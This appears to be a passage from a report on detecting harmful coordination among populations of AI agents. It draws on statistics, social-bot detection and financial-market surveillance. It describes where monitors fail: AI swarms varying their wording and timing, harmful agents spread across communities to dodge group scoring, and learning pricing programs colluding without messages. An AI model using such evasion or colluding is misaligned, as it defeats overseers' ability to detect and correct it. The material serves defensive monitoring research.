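Even a real community usually has an innocent explanation. Agents that work for one company, share a codebase or run during the same hours will have many contacts with each other. The division that best fits the data may also be irrelevant to the analyst's question. Decelle and colleagues tested their method on a well-known social network of a karate club with two factions. One solution matched the factions, but another, which separated members with many connections from those with few, fitted the data better.

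*Community detection in networks* (2014), an earlier paper with the same main title as Fortunato and Hric's guide, compared detected communities with known groups of nodes in a range of networks. Its results cast doubt on inferring hidden traits of nodes from network structure alone, and harmful intent is such a trait.

To show that agents are coordinating, an analyst needs to compare their behaviour with what would be expected without coordination. A null model provides this comparison through a randomised version of the data, and a permutation test produces many such versions by shuffling the real records. The analyst calculates a chosen measure of coordination on the real data and on perhaps 999 shuffled copies. If nine copies score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%, which means a score this high would be rare if the null model were true.

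Guimerà and colleagues recommend comparing a network's modularity (Q) with that of randomly shuffled copies. The search for the best division has to run on every copy as well, because searching raises Q in random networks too. Even then, one tight group can make Q significant when the other communities are noise.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst shuffles the data. Suppose two agents each edit a shared site 60 times a day, and 30 times an edit by one falls in the same minute as an edit by the other. If the null model spreads the edits over the whole day, it predicts 60 × 60/1,440, or 2.5 matches, and the agents appear to be coordinating closely. If both agents run only during the same two hours, a null model that keeps the edits within those hours predicts 60 × 60/120, or 30 matches, the same number as in the log.

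The second null model isn't always the right one. If the agents chose those two hours because they had agreed to act together, the model would treat the evidence of their agreement as background. Farine (2017), in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, notes that different null models often test different hypotheses. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, report high error rates when the shuffling doesn't match the researcher's hypothesis. A permutation test also went wrong on a wiki used by AI agents.

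Biologists often have to account for animals that meet only because they live in the same place. *High-resolution tracking of hyrax social interactions highlights nighttime drivers of animal sociality* tested whether hyraxes, small group-living mammals, associate more than sharing a territory would explain. The researchers had no direct data on territories, so they used community detection to estimate which animals were likely to meet by chance, and shuffled the records only within those groups. The detected communities therefore stood in for shared territory. A monitor could similarly shuffle records only among agents that share a tool or project, then check whether some of them interact more than that sharing would explain.

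If an operator can rerun the agents, a run in which they don't interact is a better null model than any shuffling of the observed data. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) proposes re-analysing published simulations with matched runs of this kind. According to the paper, researchers treat interacting copies of an agent as independent samples, which makes their results look more certain than they are.

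### Testing links between pairs of agents

An analyst may want to know whether agents that message each other also act alike. Researchers who study social media bots measure similar behavior with a co-action network, which links accounts that do unusually similar things at similar times. An ordinary test of whether messaging correlates with similar behavior assumes that pairs of agents are independent observations. Among 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, but they are not independent because each agent belongs to 99 of them, and one very busy agent can affect all 99.

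The quadratic assignment procedure deals with this by shuffling agents instead of pairs. It grew out of a test that Nathan Mantel published in 1967 for finding cases of disease that were close in both time and space. *Asymptotic theory of the quadratic assignment procedure for dyadic data analysis* (Shi and Ding, 2024) describes how it works. The analyst puts messages in one table and similarity of actions in another, with a row and a column for each agent, and calculates the correlation between the tables. The analyst then shuffles the agents' names in one table, moving each agent's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation. This keeps the table's hubs and groups but changes which agents are in them. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a correlation at least as strong as the original.

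The five-agent office from earlier is small enough to check by hand. Its message map and file map have no edges in common, but the same is true of 37% of all possible relabellings, so the lack of overlap could easily be due to chance. Even if both message edges had also been in the file map, the p-value would have been 17%, so the office has too few agents for this test to find a significant overlap.

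Ignoring the dependence between pairs can produce many false positives in larger groups. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, simulated counts, such as numbers of messages, among 20 to 100 actors with no true effect. A standard test that should have had a false positive rate of about 5% had a rate of up to 96%. With a relabelling test and a model that allowed for how much each actor sends and receives, the rate was between 3.5% and 7%.

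A significant result could reflect either collusion or a shared assignment, since both would make the two tables correlated. To account for shared assignments, the regression version of the procedure can include a third table that records which agents share a project. One form removes whatever the project table predicts from the message table, then shuffles the agent labels on only the remainder. Shi and Ding advise dividing the estimated effect by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled results, because the raw estimate can give too many false positives when other factors are involved. The regression can adjust only for factors that somebody recorded.

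### Rare groups and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful agents are rare. Suppose that 100 agents in a population of 1,000,000 belong to a harmful group, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful agents | Harmless agents |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged agents are harmful, or about one in 102, because the base rate is low: only one in 10,000 agents is harmful. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless agent in 10,000. Permutation tests have the same problem, since testing 10,000 innocent communities at the 5% level gives about 500 significant results.

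One way to reduce false alarms is to review agents in stages, with a quick test for every agent and a more careful one for those it flags. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it leaves 98 harmful agents and about 100 harmless ones. A third such test would leave 97 harmful agents and one harmless one. But if half of the harmless agents flagged by the first test have unusual, legitimate jobs that also trigger the second, about 5,000 false alarms would remain. Human reviewers may make more independent judgements, but checking all 10,098 flagged agents at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

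Another reply is to score groups instead of individuals, which helps by pooling evidence from their members. Grouping alone may not improve the base rate. If the population consists of 10,000 groups of 100 and one group is harmful, the base rate is still one in 10,000. But an innocent group would have one flagged member on average, and the harmful group would have 99. If the monitor investigates only groups with at least ten flagged members, the chance of any false alarm among the innocent groups is below one in a thousand. A much weaker detector would also work, because one that caught only 30% of harmful agents would still flag about 30 in the harmful group.

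Group scoring also works fairly well despite the resolution limit. If Leiden merged the harmful agents into a community of 5,000, about 148 of its members would be flagged, compared with the 50 expected by chance. Group scoring fails if the harmful agents are spread across 100 communities, because each would have about two flagged members, too few to stand out. It also fails if false alarms cluster. If they came from 100 harmless groups, each with every member flagged because of an odd task, the monitor would again raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

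Combining independent signals can work even when each one is weak. If each of six signals is five times as common among harmful agents as among harmless ones, finding all six in one agent multiplies the odds that it is harmful by 5⁶, or 15,625. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61%. This calculation requires the signals to be independent, which is again the difficulty. Message volume, number of contacts and number of shared files all rise when an agent is busy, so together they may provide little more evidence than one signal. One innocent cause is less likely to produce signals from different kinds of record, such as an unusual position in the network, a suspicious message and a price that stays high without a cost to explain it.

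The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged agents. Keeping full logs for all 10,098 of them means storing extra data on about 1% of the population, which might be reasonable if it provides records of 99 of the 100 harmful agents. But shutting them all down would also stop 9,999 harmless agents.

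## What monitoring of social media bots has shown

Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for small, harmful groups among millions of ordinary social media accounts. Platforms have published lists of accounts that they believe belonged to real campaigns, which gives these researchers an advantage over people who monitor AI agents. Detectors work well on campaigns similar to those used to develop them, but much worse on new ones.

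### From single accounts to groups

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first work on detecting automated accounts, or bots, in social networks to January 2010. Early detectors classified each account separately. Researchers trained a classifier on accounts that people had labelled as bot or human, using features such as the timing of posts. Botometer, the classifier that social scientists used most, had more than 1,200 features. Early bots were easy to catch because they had sparse profiles and few friends.

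Bot makers responded by making each account more convincing. By 2016 they were using stolen names and photographs, gaining large numbers of real followers, and mixing a few malicious messages with many neutral ones. In an experiment Cresci describes, social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24% of the time. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

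Classifiers also made many mistakes. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran Botometer daily for three months on 4,134 accounts, including openly declared bots and members of the US Congress and the German parliament. They counted an account as a bot if it scored above 0.76, a cut-off from an earlier study, and assumed 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. Botometer's precision, the share of flagged accounts that were bots, was 59%. Its recall, the share of all bots that it flagged, was 20%. Among 1,000 accounts, it would therefore flag 30 of the 150 bots, along with 21 people.

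Botometer's precision fell to 24% and its recall to 10% when the human accounts were all German politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked 27 wrongly flagged politicians by hand and found only one whose account showed any automation. Scores also changed over time. Over three months, 27% of one set of bots scored above the cut-off at some times and below it at others. A later version of Botometer performed better overall.

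From about 2012, several research teams began looking for groups of coordinated accounts instead of examining accounts one at a time. Cresci classified more than 230 published detectors and found that in 2018, for the first time, more of the new ones analysed groups than single accounts. An operator can make one account look human, but running hundreds of accounts for the same purpose leaves similar traces in all of them. The case for monitoring AI agents at the population level rests on the same reasoning. Group detectors can still miss a small, loosely coordinated group that leaves too little evidence, or mistake a highly coordinated group of people for bots.

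### The co-action method

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general way to find such groups by building a co-action network:

1. Choose a trace that independent accounts would be unlikely to share, such as the same links, images or posting times. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Connect each account to every trace it left. The resulting network has two kinds of node, accounts and traces.
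3. Give rare traces more weight than popular ones.
4. Compare every pair of accounts, and join them with an edge whose weight is their similarity. This step, called projection, leaves a network of accounts only.
5. Remove the weak edges.
6. Read off the clusters that remain, and inspect them by hand.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst studies the links that 1,000 accounts shared. Three of the accounts are P, Q and R:

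| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 500 | 1.10 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Little-known petition | 4 | 5.53 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Casino page | 4 | 5.53 | | ✓ | |
| Football forum | 4 | 5.53 | | | ✓ |

Each link's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. To compare two accounts, the analyst adds up the squared weights of the links both accounts shared, then divides the total by the product of the two accounts' lengths. An account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all the links it shared.

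P and Q share the petition, so their similarity is 5.53²/(5.63 × 7.81), or 0.69. P and R share only the news story, so their similarity is 1.10²/(5.63 × 5.63), or 0.04. Q and R share nothing, so their similarity is 0. Without the weights, P's similarity to both Q and R would have been 0.5. If the analyst keeps only edges above 0.5, P and Q form a cluster and R drops out.

In practice, one shared petition would be very weak evidence. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that retweeted the same messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in Syria, they included only accounts with at least ten retweets and kept only the strongest 0.5% of edges.

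The file map of the five-agent office was an unweighted co-action network. Weighting would weaken the links that the popular manual created among a thousand agents, because a file that everyone opens gets a weight of only 0.69.

Many people share the same link, but independent people rarely do so repeatedly within seconds of each other, so timing can make ordinary sharing suspicious. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search that linked accounts if they had retweeted the same message within 10 seconds of its posting. Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute periods to look for groups promoting cryptocurrencies, because shorter periods gave too few matches and longer ones gave too many false matches.

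The method found groups that a bot classifier would have missed. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their five case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

A fixed similarity cut-off is more likely to wrongly flag busy accounts, because they overlap more by chance. Silva and colleagues replace it with a null model that shuffles who shared what while approximately preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. Under this model, the typical similarity between two independent accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would rarely produce a similarity that high for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but would typically produce a higher one for the more active pair (p > 0.9).

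### Performance on new campaigns

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, made the test more realistic in two ways. They compared ten state-backed Twitter campaigns with real communities that also coordinate, including the US Congress, the UK Parliament and a group of academics. They also tested whether a detector could recognise campaigns that were not in its training data. For each group, they built six co-action networks, described each network with seven statistics, such as the number of edges, and trained a classifier on these 42 numbers.

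The table gives results for networks built from a week of activity. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either is low.

| Campaigns in the test | Harmful groups | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the training data | 5 in 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| New | 5 in 20 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| New | 2 in 20 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

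In the last row, more than 70% of alarms were false, even though a tenth of the groups were harmful, a far larger share than a platform would normally have. Some of the false alarms came from politicians reacting to the same event. The classifier mistook Congress for a disinformation campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address and made the same mistake with Parliament around Remembrance Sunday.

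Newer detectors have the same weakness. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used data from 20 Twitter campaigns to test detectors that analyze the text of posts and how those posts spread. The average F1 was between 0.84 and 0.92 when the training and test data came from the same state, but only 0.52 to 0.55 when they came from different states. The campaigns had not adapted to these detectors, so the drop came from differences between the states' methods, not evasion.

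The co-action method needs no training data, but its results also vary greatly between campaigns. Silva and colleagues tested versions of it on nine campaigns and measured AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, and their best version averaged about 0.75. It separated a Venezuelan campaign's accounts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but scored 0.34 on an Iranian campaign, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's.

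Only about half of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts were active enough for the method to score. Campaign accounts made up about half of those it scored, so an AUC of 0.75 would mean far more false alarms on a real platform, where such accounts are much rarer.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) ran a larger test on 26 campaigns and seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. Their method did best on reposts, with a median F1 of 0.62, while the best of 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39 on the same campaigns. But they gave their method the number of campaign accounts to look for, which a real monitor wouldn't know. The results also depended heavily on the null model. Across all kinds of action, the median F1 was 0.40 with a null model that preserved only each account's active period, and 0.18 with one that allowed for many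 people reacting to a viral post at the same time.

Their most important result for a monitor is that nearly every network contains a dense cluster, which may not be the campaign. Under one null model, their theory predicted that detection was impossible in 51 of the networks. The search still found a group denser than chance in 47 of those, but the median F1 was zero.

Combining different kinds of action helped less than expected. In theory, seven independent and equally strong signals would let a detector find a group whose signal was √7 (about 2.6) times weaker. But members of a campaign did different things, and a typical pair of accounts had evidence for only one or two of the seven kinds. A monitor that combines AI agents' messages, file use and timing could easily have the same problem.

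### Whose labels

These tests rely on Twitter's judgement of which accounts belonged to a campaign. Both Silva and Iannucci used the collection that Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) assembled in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. It pairs 26 campaigns that Twitter took down with 303,000 control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days as the campaigns.

The list omits campaigns that Twitter never caught, so a detector can score well by finding only the kind of campaign that Twitter could already find. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this affects their results. Their simplest null models, which flag nearly every coincidence in timing as suspicious, recovered the campaigns best. This would be expected if the known campaigns were the ones that made little effort to blend in.

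The way researchers collected the data could also explain it. The dataset includes the campaign accounts' full histories, often years long, but at most 100 posts per day for each control account, and only from days when the campaign was active. A detector might partly be relying on this difference.

The control group also contains errors. For example, if a campaign used the hashtag #crypto, the controls may include a spammer's network promoting a cryptocurrency. Seckin and colleagues note that if a detector correctly found this network, the finding would count as a false positive.

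Fans and activists also coordinate, without intending to deceive anyone. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day of hashtag data was 404 accounts posting through an app that sent President Trump a message about gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. Their posts were coordinated, but whether they were manipulation or a petition is debatable. Vargas and colleagues recommend treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no verdict would lead platforms to suspend legitimate users.

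Unlike Twitter, a company that runs its own AI agents can look up who started each one and for what task. It could often tell from those records whether a group of agents had a legitimate reason to work together. An outside observer of many companies' agents would have to guess, as Twitter did.

Finding a coordinated group doesn't show that it had any effect. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how messages spread during the 2019 UK election. In several state-backed campaigns, though, they had at least as much influence as accounts at the centre of the network.

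### Accounts run by AI

Most of these methods look for repetition, which language models make easy to avoid. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) argues that groups of AI agents could run influence campaigns without the usual signs. Older campaigns relied on rigid scripts and copied text. The agents in a swarm would share a goal, but each would keep its own identity and memory, write in its own style, post at its own times and adapt to replies. One operator could run thousands of these accounts, test many versions of a message and spread the most successful.

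Even a small change in what accounts share can cause a co-action network to miss their coordination. If P and Q had linked to different copies of the petition, their similarity would have been zero.

A campaign can't vary everything, however, because it has to promote something. Pacheco and colleagues expected paraphrased posts to keep the same hashtags, so they searched for accounts that posted identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts around the 2018 US midterm elections. Investigators can also compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of discussion on the messaging app Telegram, aims to measure how much coordination this can detect when posts have been paraphrased or translated. Comparing meanings would probably produce more false alarms, since people who sincerely agree say similar things.

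Some bot operators already use AI. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) cites the discovery of a large network of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. But *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that coordinated campaigns about the war still relied on concentrated retweeting and copied text. This is only weak evidence that advanced swarms are rare, because researchers are most likely to find the crudest campaigns. There is also little evidence yet that swarms have changed public opinion. *AI: the swarm is here*, by a co-author of the *Science* paper, describes the attack by OpenAI's test agents as a cybersecurity failure, not an influence operation.

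Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms run detectors continuously on live traffic, with public audits. The detectors would look for improbable coordination, not judge whether posts were true. Developers could test them on simulated social networks of AI agents, which researchers have begun to build. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend stronger proof of who is behind an account, but warn that identity checks could endanger dissidents and exclude people without documents. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form.

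The paper's proposals are meant to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, but they are not expected to stop every swarm. The paper predicts that attackers will train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. Continuous detection would also produce the kind of false alarms that Vargas and colleagues found, and campaigns would make up a much smaller share of the activity being checked than in their study.

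### Access to platform data

Outside researchers now find it very hard to test these ideas. Vargas and colleagues could download ordinary users' posts through Twitter's API, an interface for outside programs, and compare them with the company's public archive of takedowns. According to Seckin and colleagues, collecting new data became prohibitively expensive after Twitter shut down that access. In October 2026, Silva and colleagues wrote that most platforms share so little that data on past and current campaigns is extremely hard to get.

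As a result, even the 2026 evaluations use Twitter campaigns from before the release of ChatGPT. These evaluations are good evidence of how well the methods work against human operators and simple bots, but researchers outside the platforms can't yet measure how much worse the methods do against accounts run by AI.

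## What monitoring of algorithmic trading has shown

Financial regulators have the kind of access that social media researchers have lost. They can demand records of individual trades, including which account made each one, and exchanges can halt trading within seconds. Trading programs have long reacted to one another faster than any person could follow. Regulators have usually been able to explain the resulting failures, sometimes after months of work, but attempts to predict them have a poor record.

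### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell within minutes to 1,010 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close. It rebounded just as fast, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The trouble began in the E-mini, a CME-traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their account at length.

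At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. They soon sold the contracts on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. That September, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported the regulators' findings.

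By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. CME's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover. By then, other programs had spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

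In this cascade, each sale helped to cause the next, but the programs sent each other no messages and affected each other only through prices and volumes. Most of them were also behaving normally. Kirilenko and colleagues examined over 15,000 accounts and identified 16 high-frequency traders that had accounted for about a third of trading volume on the three previous days. These traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it. As a group, they held at most about 4,000 contracts at any time during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

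A monitor that compared each of the 16 with its own past would therefore have found little wrong. It could have flagged the fund, whose sale was the largest one-day change in position by any E-mini trader that year. But large sales are legal and usually harmless. The same fund had once sold as many contracts over more than five hours without causing a crash. This sale was dangerous because it was fast and everyone else combined could hold only a small amount.

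The crash lasted about half an hour. The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days later and their final report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. For the preliminary report alone, SEC staff collected data on 19 billion traded shares and millisecond-by-millisecond quotes for more than 7,800 securities, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

Even then the account was incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the E-mini that day and on many others. Spoofing means placing large orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, then cancelling them before anyone can accept. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, though people still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they couldn't see cancelled orders. A log of AI agents' completed actions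 would have the same gap if it left out the actions they attempted or withdrew.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. According to an SEC order, its router sent millions of orders to the market while handling 212 small customer orders, resulting in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. New orders sent to the eighth activated old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling.

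The failure didn't depend on anything spreading between firms, and Knight could have found the fault in its own records. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error, according to an SEC press release. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the losses without anyone reading an email. Per-agent monitoring with a hard limit is enough for a failure of this kind, and a map of the whole market would have added very little.

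### A record of every order

After the flash crash, the SEC required exchanges to build a single record of trading called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works. Exchanges and brokers report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or complete an order. The system links these reports into one history for each order, even if the order passes through several firms. It also gives each customer a code so regulators can follow a customer across brokers.

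The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and the exchanges finished the system in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The expected volume in the original plan was 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system took in about 611 billion per trading day, or 154 trillion over the year. Building it had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, almost eight times the estimate, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*. The SEC had expected running it to cost about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget was $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, is $156 million.

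Privacy concerns have also reduced what the CAT holds. It no longer has to collect customers' names and addresses, so a regulator must ask the broker which customer a code refers to. Investigators can still see that the same customer placed a suspicious set of orders through five brokers, and links of this kind are most of what a network analysis needs.

The CAT's legal position is unsettled. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's division of the system's costs but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade between the exchange and the two brokers, and a trade group and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged that arrangement too. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT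 and paying for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

The November proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast program to trade many times, so even this record may not show which firm acted first. The CAT covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not contain the E-mini trades that set off the flash crash. Firms also have until the next morning to report, which is too late to stop a crash that lasts minutes.

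### Automatic brakes

CME's system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds during the crash. It triggers a pause when a chain of automatic sales is about to push the price outside a set range, so it can act without identifying what started the sales. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, according to FIA's *special report cftc and sec hold first meeting joint advisory committee*. This one case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but a pause gives traders time to place new orders while the selling programs have to wait.

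US regulators have since extended the idea to individual stocks. For the largest companies, trades during most of the day must take place within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. Another circuit breaker halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

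The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, when investors were selling because of the pandemic. The selling was mainly a reaction to shared news, not to other programs' trades, but the breaker works the same way in both cases. This is a big advantage because contagion and common cause are hard to tell apart during a failure.

Trading halts can also cause problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015 in 471 stocks and funds. Traders find it hard to value a fund that holds hundreds of stocks when many of those stocks have stopped trading. Halting one agent in a team could similarly leave the others waiting for its work or acting on old information.

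### Early-warning signals

After the flash crash, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed that regulators watch a measure called VPIN, which they describe in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World* (2012). It divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume, typically a fiftieth of an average day's trading, and estimates how one-sided each bucket is:

VPIN = average of |buys − sells| / bucket size, over the last 50 buckets

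"Buys" are trades that the buyer initiated, and "sells" are trades that the seller initiated. If a bucket of 1,000 contracts has 700 buys and 300 sells, its imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. Very one-sided trading may mean some traders know something the others don't. The firms that usually trade with everyone then keep losing money to those better-informed traders and may withdraw. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was abnormally high in the hours before the crash.

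Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN reached its record after the crash, not before it. They also found that it predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that its limited predictive power came mostly from a mechanical link with trading volume. The link arises because the usual version of VPIN estimates who initiated trades from price changes, counting most of a minute's volume as buys if the price rises over that minute and as sells if it falls.

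A simple calculation shows how busier trading alone can raise VPIN. On an ordinary day, a bucket takes about eight minutes to fill. If price changes are purely random, the imbalances from different minutes partly cancel out, and VPIN averages about 0.16. If trading becomes eight times as busy, each bucket covers only one minute, so nothing cancels and VPIN rises to about 0.5, even though price changes are still random. Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had calculated VPIN differently from the original proposal. Still, anyone who designs a warning index for AI agents should first check that it works better than a simple count of agent activity.

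Other researchers have tried to measure directly how much trading is a reaction to earlier trading. They use the Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + sum over past events of φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of events caused from outside, such as by news, and φ is the extra rate that an event at time tᵢ adds, which fades with time. The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. It plays the same role as the reproduction number. If n is below 1, each outside event leads to 1/(1 − n) events in all, counting itself. That is 1.4 events when n is 0.3, 3.3 when it is 0.7 and 20 when it is 0.95.

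Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to price changes in the E-mini. They found that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007, which suggested that automated trading had made price changes much more likely to trigger further price changes. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found that n was close to 1 throughout.

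The disagreement is largely about how long an event can keep triggering others. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that an event's influence fades quickly and estimated n over short periods. Hardiman and colleagues used a φ with a long tail, so an event can have effects for days. If one price change leads to another several hours later, the first method attributes the later change to news, while the second counts it as triggered.

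Filimonov and Sornette later argued that estimates near 1 can be an artefact. If news arrives in bursts but the model assumes a constant μ, the fit will overstate how much trades trigger one another. This is again the problem of separating contagion from common cause, and millions of precisely timed events were not enough to solve it. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, n can't serve as an alarm either, because it was near 1 on ordinary days too. Anyone fitting a Hawkes model to agents' logs should therefore try several forms of φ and let μ vary before trusting the result.

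### DebtRank

VPIN and the Hawkes model treat a market as one stream of events and do not represent the connections between participants. *DebtRank: Too Central to Fail?* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced DebtRank, which uses the network of debts between banks to estimate how much damage each bank could do to the others.

Suppose bank X fails while owing 30 to bank Y, which has 100 in capital to absorb losses. Y loses 30% of its capital. Y owes 50 to bank Z, which also has 100 in capital. Z's loans to Y are now riskier, so DebtRank assigns Z a loss of 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If Y and Z each make up a fifth of the banking system by value, X's DebtRank is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 9% of the system. A model that counted only bankruptcies would show no damage to Y or Z, since both survive. In the original version of DebtRank, each bank passes on its losses only once. This stops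 losses from circulating forever, but can understate them when banks owe money to each other.

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to institutions that received emergency loans from the US Federal Reserve between 2008 and 2010. They found a tightly connected group of 22 institutions, any one of which could have damaged a large part of the system at the height of the crisis. But the analysis was retrospective, and it used shareholdings as a substitute for data on what the institutions owed each other, which they did not have.

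A similar measure could identify the AI agent whose failure would do the most harm, which isn't always the one with the most connections. But the edges are harder to weight than in a network of banks, which record their debts and capital in dollars. An operator would have to estimate how much each agent depends on another's output, for example by corrupting one agent's output in a test and measuring how much worse the others do.

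### Collusion without communication

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which each seller set its prices with Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error which action earns the most in each situation. The programs could see past prices but couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. After a very large number of rounds, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

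To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which made undercutting unprofitable. These were simple programs in a small, stable market, and they needed far more rounds of practice than would be practical for most real sellers.

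In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar behaviour in simulated financial markets, with two separate causes. In some conditions, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading, much like Calvano's sellers. In others, they developed a bias against aggressive trading because a program that tried it and lost money by bad luck stopped using that strategy, even though it would have been profitable on average. All the programs shared this bias, so they all traded cautiously and kept their profits high.

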